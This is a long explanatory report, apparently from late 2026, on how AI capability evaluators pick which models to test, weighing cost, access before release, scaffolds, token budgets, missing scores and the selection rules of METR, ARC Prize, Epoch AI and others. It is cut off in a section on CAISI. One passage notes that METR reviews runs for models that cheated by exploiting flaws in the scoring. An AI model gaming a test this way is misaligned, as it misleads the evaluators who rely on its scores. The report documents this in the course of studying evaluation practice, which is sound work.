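# Choosing which AI models to test: cost, coverage and access before release in capability evaluations

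## Models, versions and coverage: the basic terms

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, such as answering graduate-level science questions, fixing a bug in real software or breaking into a practice computer network. Separate tests measure how the model usually behaves. Developers run capability evaluations on their own models. Outside evaluators run them too, including government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), nonprofits such as METR, companies such as Irregular, and the academic group behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Some evaluators, such as the research nonprofit Epoch AI, combine their own runs with scores from official leaderboards and other outside sources.

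No evaluator tests every model. Which ones it tests depends on money, staff time and permission, and any general statement about what AI can do is based on the models tested. To judge such a statement, readers need to know what the evaluator tested and what it left out, and both are harder to establish than they seem.

### What "we tested model X" can mean

A language model on its own only produces text. To have it do a long task, an evaluator wraps it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff set up access to the model, try it on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. Getting a model to show its full ability in this way is called elicitation. Staff then run every task in a larger set six times independently, limiting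 the time and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each run. The score applies to this whole setup, which Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes as a "model × scaffold × token-budget product". A full description should also include the model's snapshot and effort setting.

A snapshot is one saved version of a model, taken during or after training. METR's list has an entry for "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", where "early" marks which version of Anthropic's model METR had. Snapshots with the same name can differ in capability. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, quotes AISI's report that a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview completed the second of AISI's two simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Public records often make the version even harder to identify. Reuel, Chim and colleagues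 (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, found results for one model filed under "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and only the second label identifies a particular version.

How much the scaffold matters is less settled. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold alone makes a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between METR's own general-purpose scaffolds and the ones Anthropic and OpenAI sell for their own models. When METR recomputed the comparison on many random resamples of the data, Anthropic's Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of them, and OpenAI's Codex did so in only 14.5%. The two findings are compatible because METR compared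 scaffolds that all worked reasonably well and had picked its own scaffold separately for each model, while Epoch AI described the largest gaps on one test and notes that the scaffold affects weaker models most. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also found uneven effects in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data, where some specialist scaffolds brought large gains and others did not.

Many models also have an effort setting, usually low, medium or high, which controls how much they reason before answering. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested two models at all three levels on 161 tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.3% at low, 34.2% at medium and 55.9% at high. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 57.8%, 61.5% and 60.2%, so it did no better at high than at medium. "High" also doesn't mean the same thing across developers, because settings with the same name work through different mechanisms, as *What Effort Level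 Should I Choose?* (2026) notes.

The token budget is the total number of tokens a model may use on a task before the evaluator stops it. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. But a larger budget does not always help. When METR raised the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the model's preliminary result barely changed, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that kept hitting its limit on a set of hacking problems but gained almost nothing from a much larger budget.

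A low token cap can be a deliberate choice. In one series of measurements, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens, knowing that this understates what they can do. The cap lets AISI compare figures across models, which would otherwise succeed too often for the measurement to work. However, AISI and Irregular both found that newer models make better use of large budgets than older ones, so the same cap probably understates a new model's ability more than an old one's.

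Scores also depend on the infrastructure used to run the model and the test. Anthropic ran one coding test under six allowances of computing resources to measure how much the allowance alone changed scores. Epoch AI accessed an open model through an intermediary and found that the effort setting never reached one of the companies hosting the model, so low, medium and high effort all performed the same. Anyone who didn't know this would have concluded from the three scores that effort made no difference to the model.

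All this makes it hard to count tested models. Three effort settings, two scaffolds and two budgets give twelve ways to test one snapshot, and somebody has to choose which result to report when a table gives each model one line. For its index of overall capability, Epoch AI takes a model's highest score on each test across effort settings and hosting companies. This suits questions about the upper end of ability, but it gives models tested in more ways more chances at a high score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, instead keep one setting per model, typically the one its developer puts forward. This avoids the extra chances but leaves the selection largely to the developer.

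### Public, pre-release and internal models

The model's release status determines whether an outsider can run any of these combinations. A public model is one that customers can use by paying for online access or by downloading it. An evaluator needs money and time to test it, but no special permission.

A pre-release model is one that an evaluator tests before the developer releases it. Outside evaluators can do this only if the developer gives them access, and the developer may set conditions. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its November 2025 release under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's public account.

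An internal model is one that the developer uses but has not released, and perhaps never will. Outsiders may not know that it exists.

These labels describe a model's status on a particular date. A model can be internal in March, pre-release in May and public in June, and the snapshot an evaluator saw in May might not be the one customers get.

### The score matrix

A score matrix is a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each test. The example below is invented.

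| Model | Science questions | Coding tasks | Hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (public) | 58 | 35 | 12 |
| B (public, expensive to run) | 79 | *empty: the evaluator could not afford the run* | 31 |
| C (pre-release) | 84 | 71 | *empty: the evaluator had no access* |
| D (internal) | *empty: the developer has a result and did not publish it* | 74 | 46 |

Most cells in real tables of models and tests are empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered public scores for 188 models on 316 tests as of May 2026 and found scores for only 7.6% of the cells. Reuel and colleagues assembled a larger record of 5,816 models and 635 tests, with scores for 49,865 model-test pairs, or about 1.35% of those possible. For 98.2% of the scored pairs, the score comes from a single party, so usually nobody else has checked it.

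Coverage is the share of the models a conclusion is about that someone has tested. It is easy to confuse with the share of cells that are filled in a matrix of models and tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos raised the share of filled cells in their matrix to 23.3% by merging duplicates and then dropping every model with fewer than 15 scores and every test with fewer than 8, which left 84 models and 133 tests. This is sensible before fitting a statistical model, but it removed more than half of the original rows, so coverage fell for any conclusion about all 188 models.

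Coverage also depends on which models the conclusion is about. In the invented table, three of the four models have a coding score, so a claim about the coding ability of these four has 75% coverage. If the claim is only about public models, coverage falls to 50%. If it is about every model in existence, coverage can't be calculated, because nobody outside the developers knows how many internal models there are. Those models have no row in the table, so their absence is harder to notice than an empty cell.

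### Why a cell is empty

If the gaps occurred purely by chance, a low fill rate would make conclusions less precise but wouldn't bias them. Statisticians sort missing data into three categories by how far it departs from that case, a scheme that *Two-stage maximum likelihood approach for item-level missing data in regression* traces to the statistician Donald Rubin. The categories' names are notoriously bad. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) explains them with medical records.

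- **Missing completely at random:** the gaps are a random subset of all the values. If a clinic's computer lost every twentieth blood pressure reading, the lost readings would look like the surviving ones.
- **Missing at random:** the missing values may differ from the recorded ones, but other recorded facts account for the whole difference. Doctors measure young, healthy patients less often, and those patients tend to have lower blood pressure. Among patients of the same age and health, however, the missing readings look like the recorded ones.
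- **Missing not at random:** the gap depends on the missing value itself, even among cases that are otherwise alike. A doctor is more likely to weigh a patient who looks overweight, so the unrecorded weights run lower than the recorded ones, and no other entry in the file explains why.

Let *Y* be a model's score, *X* everything else on record about the model, and *R* whether the cell for that score is filled. In the first case, the probability of *R* depends on neither *X* nor *Y*. In the second, it depends only on *X*. In the third, it still depends on *Y* after *X* is taken into account.

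Model B's cell is empty because of cost, and scores missing for that reason tend to be missing at random. The price of running a model is public, so if the evaluator skipped B only because of its price, an analyst can estimate B's score from tested models of similar price. The score is not missing *completely* at random, since expensive models are often the stronger ones. The method fails if the evaluator skipped every model above a fixed price, because there are then no tested models to compare B with.

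Model C's score is missing for lack of access, and outsiders can't tell whether it is missing at random. If the developer never admits outsiders before release, the gap follows from C's release status, which is on record, and the score is missing at random. But the developer may well have run its own hacking tests first. If it grants access only when the results look reassuring, the score is missing not at random.

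Model D's developer has the science score and chose not to publish it. Of the reasons a score can be missing, this is the most likely to produce scores missing not at random, because the developer can see the score when deciding whether to publish it. *GardenBench* (2026) describes the general worry that developers can publish results from the tests on which their models do well and withhold the rest.

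None of the three causes leaves data missing completely at random. Technical accidents come closest, but even those tend to cluster. *SlopBench* (2026), which tests eighteen models for repetitive writing, is missing only 1.15% of its outputs, but all 232 missing outputs belong to three models.

A score matrix alone cannot show whether its scores are missing at random. Bhaskaran and Smeeth stress that this assumption concerns the missing values themselves, so it needs an argument from background knowledge. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tried to measure the bias. He regards scores in public tables of models and tests as missing not at random, because researchers choose which tests to report, and he applied a standard correction from economics to an archive of published machine-learning results. The correction estimates the correlation between the unrecorded reasons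 why a score is published and the unrecorded reasons why it is high. Zero would mean no selection of this kind. In 8 of 13 attempts the estimate went to plus or minus one, a sign that the data could not determine it. The rest disagreed even on direction, with 0.87 for one pair of image-recognition tests and −0.90 for machine translation. Howe offers this as a caution about method, not as an estimate. A better attempt would need a factor that affects whether a score appears but not how high it is, and he suggests conference page limits.

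### Three kinds of conclusion

People draw three kinds of conclusion from a score matrix. A ranking puts models in order, such as D ahead of C and C ahead of A on the invented coding tasks. A ceiling is a claim that no model can yet do something, such as solve half of the hacking tasks. A trend follows scores over time, usually by release date. The best-known example is METR's chart of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR warns that the list of models behind the chart is incomplete. Missing rows affect rankings, ceilings and trends differently.

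## Cost accounts: what it takes to test one more model

Many models have no row in a score matrix because nobody paid to test them. To estimate what testing them would have cost, it helps to separate the one-time cost of building a test from the cost that recurs for each model.

### What an evaluator pays once

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes how METR timed human experts before it could place any model on its time-horizon scale, which depends on how long each task takes a person. The experts are contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. Part of the task set, RE-Bench, has seven machine-learning research problems with a limit of eight hours each. Hugging Face counts 71 expert attempts at them, which is up to 568 hours of skilled work. Other tests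 need a different kind of preparation, such as the 8,316 separate grading criteria in PaperBench, in which a model tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers.

Doing a lot of computation at the start can reduce the computation needed for every later test. NAS-Bench-101, a test of methods for designing neural networks, used more than 100 years of processor time to train networks in advance. Researchers can now look up results that would otherwise take from one to over 100 GPU-hours per run.

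These costs are fixed only until the test needs updating. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger set. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index, rebuilt the index in October with two new tests and three upgraded ones, and dropped three others.

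### What each further model costs

The cost of adding one model is roughly

*n* × *k* × (tokens × price + grading + computer hire) + staff time,

where *n* is the number of tasks, *k* is the number of times the model attempts each one, and the terms in brackets are for a single attempt.

On PaperBench, for example, OpenAI's o1 used about $400 of tokens per paper, or $8,000 for all 20, according to Hugging Face. Grading with a smaller model, o3-mini, cost another $1,320, and renting processors brought the total to about $9,500. Grading with o1 instead would have cost about $16,600, twice as much as the attempts. Many groups cannot afford the full benchmark, so OpenAI also built a reduced version that skips running the code and costs about $4,200.

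In MLE-bench, a model enters 75 data-science competitions and gets 24 hours on a processor for each. That takes 1,800 processor-hours, or $2,700 at $1.50 an hour, and tokens for o1-preview bring the total to about $5,500. Choosing a model with cheaper tokens would not reduce the $2,700 processor cost.

The broadest account comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models on nine benchmarks. (A run here is one attempt at one task.) The average is $1.84 a run and $494 for each of the 81 pairs of model and benchmark. But the average is a poor guide to any particular pair, as Hugging Face's figures for one full pass through a test show:

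| Test | One full pass | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | all customer-service tasks for an airline | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | all general-assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | 7 research problems, processor hire only | $140 to $840 |
| MLE-bench | 75 competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | 20 papers | about $9,500 |

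The most expensive GAIA run cost over 360 times as much as the cheapest. Token prices account for part of that gap, since Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scaffold also affects cost. A separate project, Exgentic, spent $22,000 running different agent configurations on the same tasks and found a 33-fold spread in cost.

Spending more doesn't reliably produce a higher score either. On GAIA, one scaffold with OpenAI's o3 cost $2,828 and got 28.5% of the tasks right, while a different agent got 57.6% right for $1,686. So when an evaluator skips a model as too expensive, the obstacle may be the scaffold it planned to use. This complicates using tested models of similar price to estimate scores that are missing because of cost, as described earlier. A model's token price is public, but what a particular evaluator would have paid to test it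 usually isn't.

Testing models was expensive even before agents. In 2022, Stanford's HELM project ran 30 language models on 42 sets of questions for roughly $100,000 in total, with fees for a single model ranging from $85 to $10,926. Later researchers found that a small fraction of those questions would have produced nearly the same ranking. That kind of saving is much harder to get with agent tasks.

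### The bill for the newest models

Artificial Analysis runs much the same procedure on every major release, so its index gives the longest series of costs. In 2025, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, the company spent about $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, and about $2,400 testing more than 80 non-reasoning models. Testing o1, one of the reasoning models, cost 25 times as much as testing GPT-4o. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, the news site The Decoder and the company's own announcements report later costs.

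| Period | Model | Cost of one index run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI o1 | $2,767 | *Benchmarking Costs Climb* |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $1,498 | *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $2,486 | The Decoder |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, maximum effort | about $4,800 | Artificial Analysis |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $9,940 | The Decoder |
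| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | at least about $16,700 | calculated below |

The last figure comes from token counts and list prices. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports 275 million output tokens and 28.3 billion input tokens for the run. The input is large because an agent usually sends its whole history back to the model at every step. Developers charge much less for input that the model has recently processed and stored. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices per million tokens of $0.20 for stored input, $8 for new input and $40 for output. At those prices, the output cost $11,000, and the input would have cost $5,660 if all of it had been stored, for a total of about $16,700. Some of the input must have been new, and each 1% charged at the full price adds about $2,200, so the true total could be well above that.

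Artificial Analysis now leads with a different number, the cost per task, which was $26.54 for this model. This is a weighted average in which long agent tasks count for much more than short questions, so multiplying it by the number of tasks would badly overstate the total. The questions and repeats that Artificial Analysis lists for the index's nine tests add up to 6,252 attempts per model, and about 4,000 of those are short questions that count for only a quarter of the index.

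Costs in the table rose because the tests became harder and the models became more expensive to run. Claude Fable 5.1 helps to separate the two causes. At its second-highest effort setting, it cost $2.72 per task on the version of Artificial Analysis' index used in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives $10.85 for the same setting on the October version. The model had not changed, so the increase comes from the new tests, and possibly in part from a change in how the company averages costs. When it introduced the measure in June 2026, the company divided total cost by the number of tasks.

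The cost per task rose from $10.85 for Fable 5.1 to $26.54 for Fable 5.2, with each model at its best-scoring setting. The tests were almost the same, and Anthropic had cut its token prices by a fifth in between, but the newer model generated 275 million tokens, compared with 110 million for the older one.

### Cheaper scores and a more expensive frontier

Reports that AI is rapidly getting cheaper are also correct, but they are about the cost of reaching a fixed score. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured this alongside the cost of running the best model available. They took the number of tokens that models used in Epoch AI's tests and multiplied it by the lowest price on offer at each date between April 2024 and November 2025. Then they fitted the equation

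log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × (score, on a logit scale) + β₂ × (date),

in which β₂ is the yearly change in cost with the score held constant. They fitted it to the models that offered the best value at the time, leaving out any that an earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

For these models, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) on competition mathematics. Both intervals are wide. The estimate for the software problems of SWE-bench Verified is 4.7, but it rests on 13 data points and its interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data don't rule out a price increase.

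Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This estimate is based on even weaker evidence, since the data include only five to seven record-holders for each test. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both trends can hold at once. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next small gain in score takes a hundred times as much of it, setting a new record costs ten times as much.

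The pattern continued in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and by mid-November the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched its index score at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Also in November, Fable 5.2 set a new record at more than four times GPT-6 Astra's cost per task, which Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* lists as $6.24.

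Waiting does little to lower the cost of testing a model that an evaluator has already skipped for lack of money. Gundlach and colleagues found that developers of proprietary models almost never change the price of an existing model, with only one case in their data. Instead, later models reach the same score at a lower price. After a year, the evaluator can afford to study that level of ability by testing a newer model, but testing the original still costs as much as it did before.

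Cottier, in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, argues that this delay is dangerous. Reasoning models do better the more one spends on running them, so a thorough and timely evaluation of the frontier has to be expensive, perhaps millions of dollars a year. The same capability soon becomes cheap enough for many more people to use, and anyone who skipped the expensive test will have had no warning of what those people can do. Cottier estimates that the price of a given capability falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues get much lower figures, partly because they count the extra tokens that newer models use. The argument still holds, since even a fivefold fall turns a $10,000 job into a $2,000 one within a year.

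Whether millions of dollars is a lot depends on who pays. Hugging Face points out that the cost of evaluation is still negligible for a developer that spends $50 million to $100 million on training a model. For a university group, a single GAIA pass can exceed a graduate student's annual travel budget. Cost will therefore tend to leave gaps in independent testing of the most capable models, where missing results most weaken claims about what no model can yet do.

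### List prices and real bills

Most of these figures are token counts multiplied by list prices, not amounts anyone paid. Artificial Analysis, for example, calculates cost using the share of stored input that a model typically gets rather than the share from its own test run, so its figure is closer to what a customer would pay for the same work. Hugging Face assumes standard hourly rates for processors. Gundlach and colleagues removed every model with a listed price of zero, reasoning that these were generally promotional offers.

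The actual cost can be lower because some developers give evaluators free access or credits, and a developer that tests its own model pays for computing but not for its own profit margin. It can also be higher because failed runs use tokens too. On two of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmarks, errors in the test environment affected roughly 40% of runs. Groups that worked out a price and gave up rarely publish the figure, so the known costs come mostly from groups that could afford the tests.

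Gundlach and colleagues complain that private testing companies hide their benchmark costs and historical prices, or make them hard to find. Without knowing what an evaluator would have paid to test a model, an outsider can't tell whether the evaluator left it out because of the cost or for some other reason.

### Staff time and calendar time

Cost accounts in dollars seldom include staff time. METR gives no dollar figure for testing a model, but it describes the work in enough detail to show what staff spend their time on.

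METR's staff first set up access to the model. If it is not yet public, they need controls on who can use it, and they often have to debug unfamiliar behavior in the developer's interface. For an open model, they must find a hosting company that runs it correctly and, because METR's tasks are private, keeps no record of what they send.

After elicitation, staff run the main test, with six runs per task and about 1,000 runs in total. This takes about a day in theory, but in practice the software that manages the runs breaks or a task needs repair, and staff have to restart. When the runs are finished, staff check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and people look for more by hand. Several reviewers then go through the flagged runs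 and decide on any changes to the scores before the analysis begins.

The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, so a team that handled one model at a time would test 26 to 52 a year, regardless of its token budget. A second team would double that number, but it would need people who can judge whether an unusual solution is cheating, and cheaper tokens don't speed up that judgment.

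Staff time may well cost as much as the tokens. If two people work on one model for two weeks, and each costs their employer $4,000 a week, the total is $16,000, close to the minimum token bill for Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. The salary figure is invented, but an account that omits staff time could easily miss half the cost.

### More models or more repeats

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to divide it between testing more models and testing each one more often. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent $40,000 on one pass for each of its 81 model-benchmark pairs. With eight passes, an average pair costs about $3,950 instead of $494, so the same budget covers only ten pairs, enough for one model on all nine benchmarks or all nine models on one benchmark. Repeating everything eight times would cost about $320,000. These are averages, and eight passes of the most expensive GAIA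 configuration alone would cost more than half of the $40,000.

What the repeats buy depends on where the uncertainty in a score comes from. Suppose a model attempts *n* tasks *k* times each, and the evaluator wants to know how it would do on tasks of this kind in general. The variance of its mean score is

*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*).

*B* is the between-task variance, which is large when the model nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. *W* is the within-task variance, which is large when the same model on the same task sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. More repeats shrink only the *W* term, so reducing the *B* term requires adding tasks.

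METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 give realistic values for *B* and *W*. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, the assumption most favorable to repeats, *B* is 1/6 and *W* is 1/12. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is as follows.

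| Design | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, once each | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 tasks, twice each | 200 | 4.6 points |
| 100 tasks, eight times each | 800 | 4.2 points |
| 100 tasks, any number of times | unlimited | never below 4.1 points |
| 200 tasks, once each | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 800 tasks, once each | 800 | 1.8 points |

Under these assumptions, an evaluator that goes from one pass to eight can test only one model instead of nine, and the error falls from 5.0 points to 4.2. Doubling the number of tasks would reduce the error more, at a quarter of the running cost of eight passes. METR once ran each model about eight times per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and now runs each six times. In the 100-task example, this change saves a quarter of the runs and adds less than a tenth of a point to the error.

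New tasks, however, are the expensive fixed cost described at the start, and sometimes no more are available. This is presumably why Artificial Analysis runs a physics test with only 40 questions five times and a factual test with 3,000 questions once. It also runs a set of 91 long office-work tasks only once, probably because of cost, although the formula makes that set a good candidate for repeats.

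Repeats help more when comparing two models on the same tasks. A hard task lowers both scores, so much of the between-task variance cancels out of the difference. If the two models have the same chance of success as each other on every task, it cancels completely. With the values above and 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is then 4.1 points after one pass and 1.4 after eight. The extra passes can be justified for ranking two close models, though not for a general estimate of one model's ability.

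Some questions can only be answered with repeated runs. Hugging Face cites a result from τ-bench, a customer-service test, in which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. If the agent had had the same 60% chance of success on every task, it would have passed all eight runs on fewer than 2% of them. It must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, which a single run would not have shown. By April 2026 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had paused its evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

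## Evaluators' rules and records: which models they test

Some evaluators publish a rule for choosing models. Others publish only results, so readers have to infer the rule from the list of models. Even a written rule leaves staff a lot of discretion, so it helps to compare each rule with the models the evaluator has tested.

### Choosing by expected risk

METR tends to prioritize evaluations that inform judgments about autonomy-related risk, roughly the danger from AI systems that can act for long periods without supervision. It also tests models to answer research questions "or just out of curiosity". METR does not promise comprehensive coverage, but it commits to publishing a time horizon once a model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind. It sets no deadline for publication.

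METR's log of additions to its chart runs from March 2025 to May 2026. It lists 20 models individually, along with some unspecified Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. OpenAI made eight of the 20, Anthropic six, Google two and xAI one. The other three, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking, are Chinese. Giving METR free tokens isn't enough to get a model onto the chart. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR access and tokens, but the log includes no models from Meta or Amazon.

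Epoch AI lists the models that set a record on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Eight models did so between August 2025 and June 2026. The table compares them with METR's chart as of September 2, 2026, to check whether METR covers the most capable models.

| Record-setting model | Release | METR's time horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | August 6, 2025 | none |
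| GPT-5 Pro | October 7, 2025 | standard GPT-5 only | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | February 3, 2026 | 77 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | standard GPT-5.2 only, February 4, 2026 | 55 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | February 20, 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | standard GPT-5.4 only, April 10, 2026 | 36 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | none | 132 days so far |
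| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | none | 85 days so far |

METR covered three of the eight models if only exact matches count, and six if the standard version of a model can stand in for the "Pro" version, which spends more computation on each answer. The two models it missed altogether were the newest and had the highest index scores. However, METR's chart included an early snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic offered only to selected organizations and that isn't on Epoch AI's list.

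The delays are harder to explain. A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, which is long enough to explain the delay for GPT-5.3-Codex but not for Gemini 3 Pro. A change of test probably contributed, since METR introduced its larger task set at the end of January 2026 and the results for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 appeared within a week. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models measured until then, so the better test started with fewer models to compare.

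METR's page also lists recent models that have no time horizon. On September 2 these were Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. The list omitted Fable 5, which had been out for twelve weeks and also had no time horizon.

Between June and November, METR published assessments of four models it had examined before release: Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) then presented METR's results for public models. This fits METR's stated priority of assessing risk. Anyone who judged METR's coverage from the chart alone would have wrongly concluded that it neglected the most capable models after May.

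### A price cap and a revenue threshold

The nonprofit ARC Prize has a much more specific policy. Its first two tests consist of grid puzzles, and the third, ARC-AGI-3, has models play unfamiliar games. ARC Prize allows a commercial model onto its Verified Leaderboard only if the service offering it has gross revenue of more than $10 million a month. A run on the semi-private tasks, which are unpublished and used for frontier models, may not cost more than $10,000. The company that hosts the model must also agree not to retain any of the tasks. Within these limits, ARC Prize chooses models at its discretion, and it can change the criteria or remove old models.

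ARC Prize uses the revenue threshold because it believes companies with many paying customers are under pressure to make their models generally useful, which discourages them from training a model to do well on one particular test. The threshold is not meant to measure a model's importance.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. On a set of 120 tasks, that cap would allow about $83 per task. Each effort setting is a separate run, so the cap can exclude a model's highest setting but not the others. A fixed price limit like this makes missing scores hard to estimate. The same model's lower settings offer some help, but scores typically level off as a model spends longer reasoning, and an analyst who has only the lower settings must guess where that happens.

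Results for high reasoning settings can also be missing for technical reasons. ARC Prize finds that requests time out more often at higher reasoning levels, and it sometimes can't complete a level. When it omits a level, its policy is to say so and explain why. When a model returns only some of its answers, the leaderboard counts the remaining tasks as wrong, so a low score can mean that the model failed the tasks or that it never finished them.

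Besides taking money and staff time, each test of a commercial model sends ARC Prize's private tasks to an outside company. ARC Prize accepts that some tasks may leak over time despite the agreements. Each additional test adds to this risk, which ARC Prize gives as one reason for not testing every model. It also releases a new version of the test roughly once a year, partly to replace tasks that have had too much exposure.

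Systems that don't qualify can go on a community leaderboard, which ARC Prize reviews only lightly. ARC Prize selects a few exceptional open-source entries for verification and accepts a new score only if the results on public and semi-private tasks differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. A larger difference may mean that the system was tuned to the public tasks. The rule is sensible, but it makes publication depend partly on the score itself, so the rejected scores are not missing at random.

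ARC Prize's deadline for publishing results is 30 days after release for a model tested in advance, and 30 days after the evaluation ends for a model that is already public. The second deadline doesn't limit how long ARC Prize can take to start testing a public model.

### Covering as many models as possible

Artificial Analysis's cost records show that it runs its index on every major release, and it decides which releases are major. It also tests models quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, and two days later O'Shei (2026) cited the model's index score of 65 in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*. The model took an average of 45 minutes per task, so Artificial Analysis must have run many tasks at once, started before the release, or both.

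Epoch AI gets broad coverage by using other people's tests as well as its own. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests behind the Capabilities Index, which had scores for 264 models in May 2026. Epoch AI runs 13 of the tests itself and takes the other 46 from outside. It looks for diverse, informative and challenging tests, but it can rank a model without running all of them. The index summarizes a model's capability across the tests it has been run on, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

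Other evaluators' choices therefore affect Epoch AI's index. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are among the 46 outside tests, so a model that ARC Prize excludes has less evidence behind its index score. Epoch AI publishes a range around each score, which shows some of this uncertainty. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, with a range of 159.0 to 164.9. Fable 5 is only 0.8 points ahead, so the order of the two is uncertain.

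Epoch AI covers far fewer models when the testing is more demanding. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two had the highest scores on its index. Readers don't know whether a high score would have meant useful work from the other models on the index.

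The Holistic Agent Leaderboard had broad coverage until it stopped adding models. In mid-November 2026, its home page, Princeton University's *HAL*, still carried a notice about the pause and gave no rule for selecting models. The leaderboard had reached 26,597 runs, about 4,900 more than in the $40,000 project described earlier. But no model in the top three on any of the nine benchmarks is newer than Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. On GAIA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still has the best result, 74.5%.

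Those results are still useful for comparing the tested models, but they no longer show the limit of what AI can do. Even before the pause, a new scaffold could change the results. Opus 4.5 did so much better on CORE-Bench, a scientific programming test, with Claude Code than with the original scaffold that the team declared the test solved. Its score with Claude Code was 77.8% under automatic grading and 95.5% under manual grading. Princeton University still tests some newer models on a separate reliability dashboard, which includes GPT-5.2 at medium effort.

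### Chinese models and American comparators

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, gets some of its priorities from the White House. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to study frontier models from China and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of them.

In September 2025, CAISI published a 19-benchmark comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. The DeepSeek models were R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

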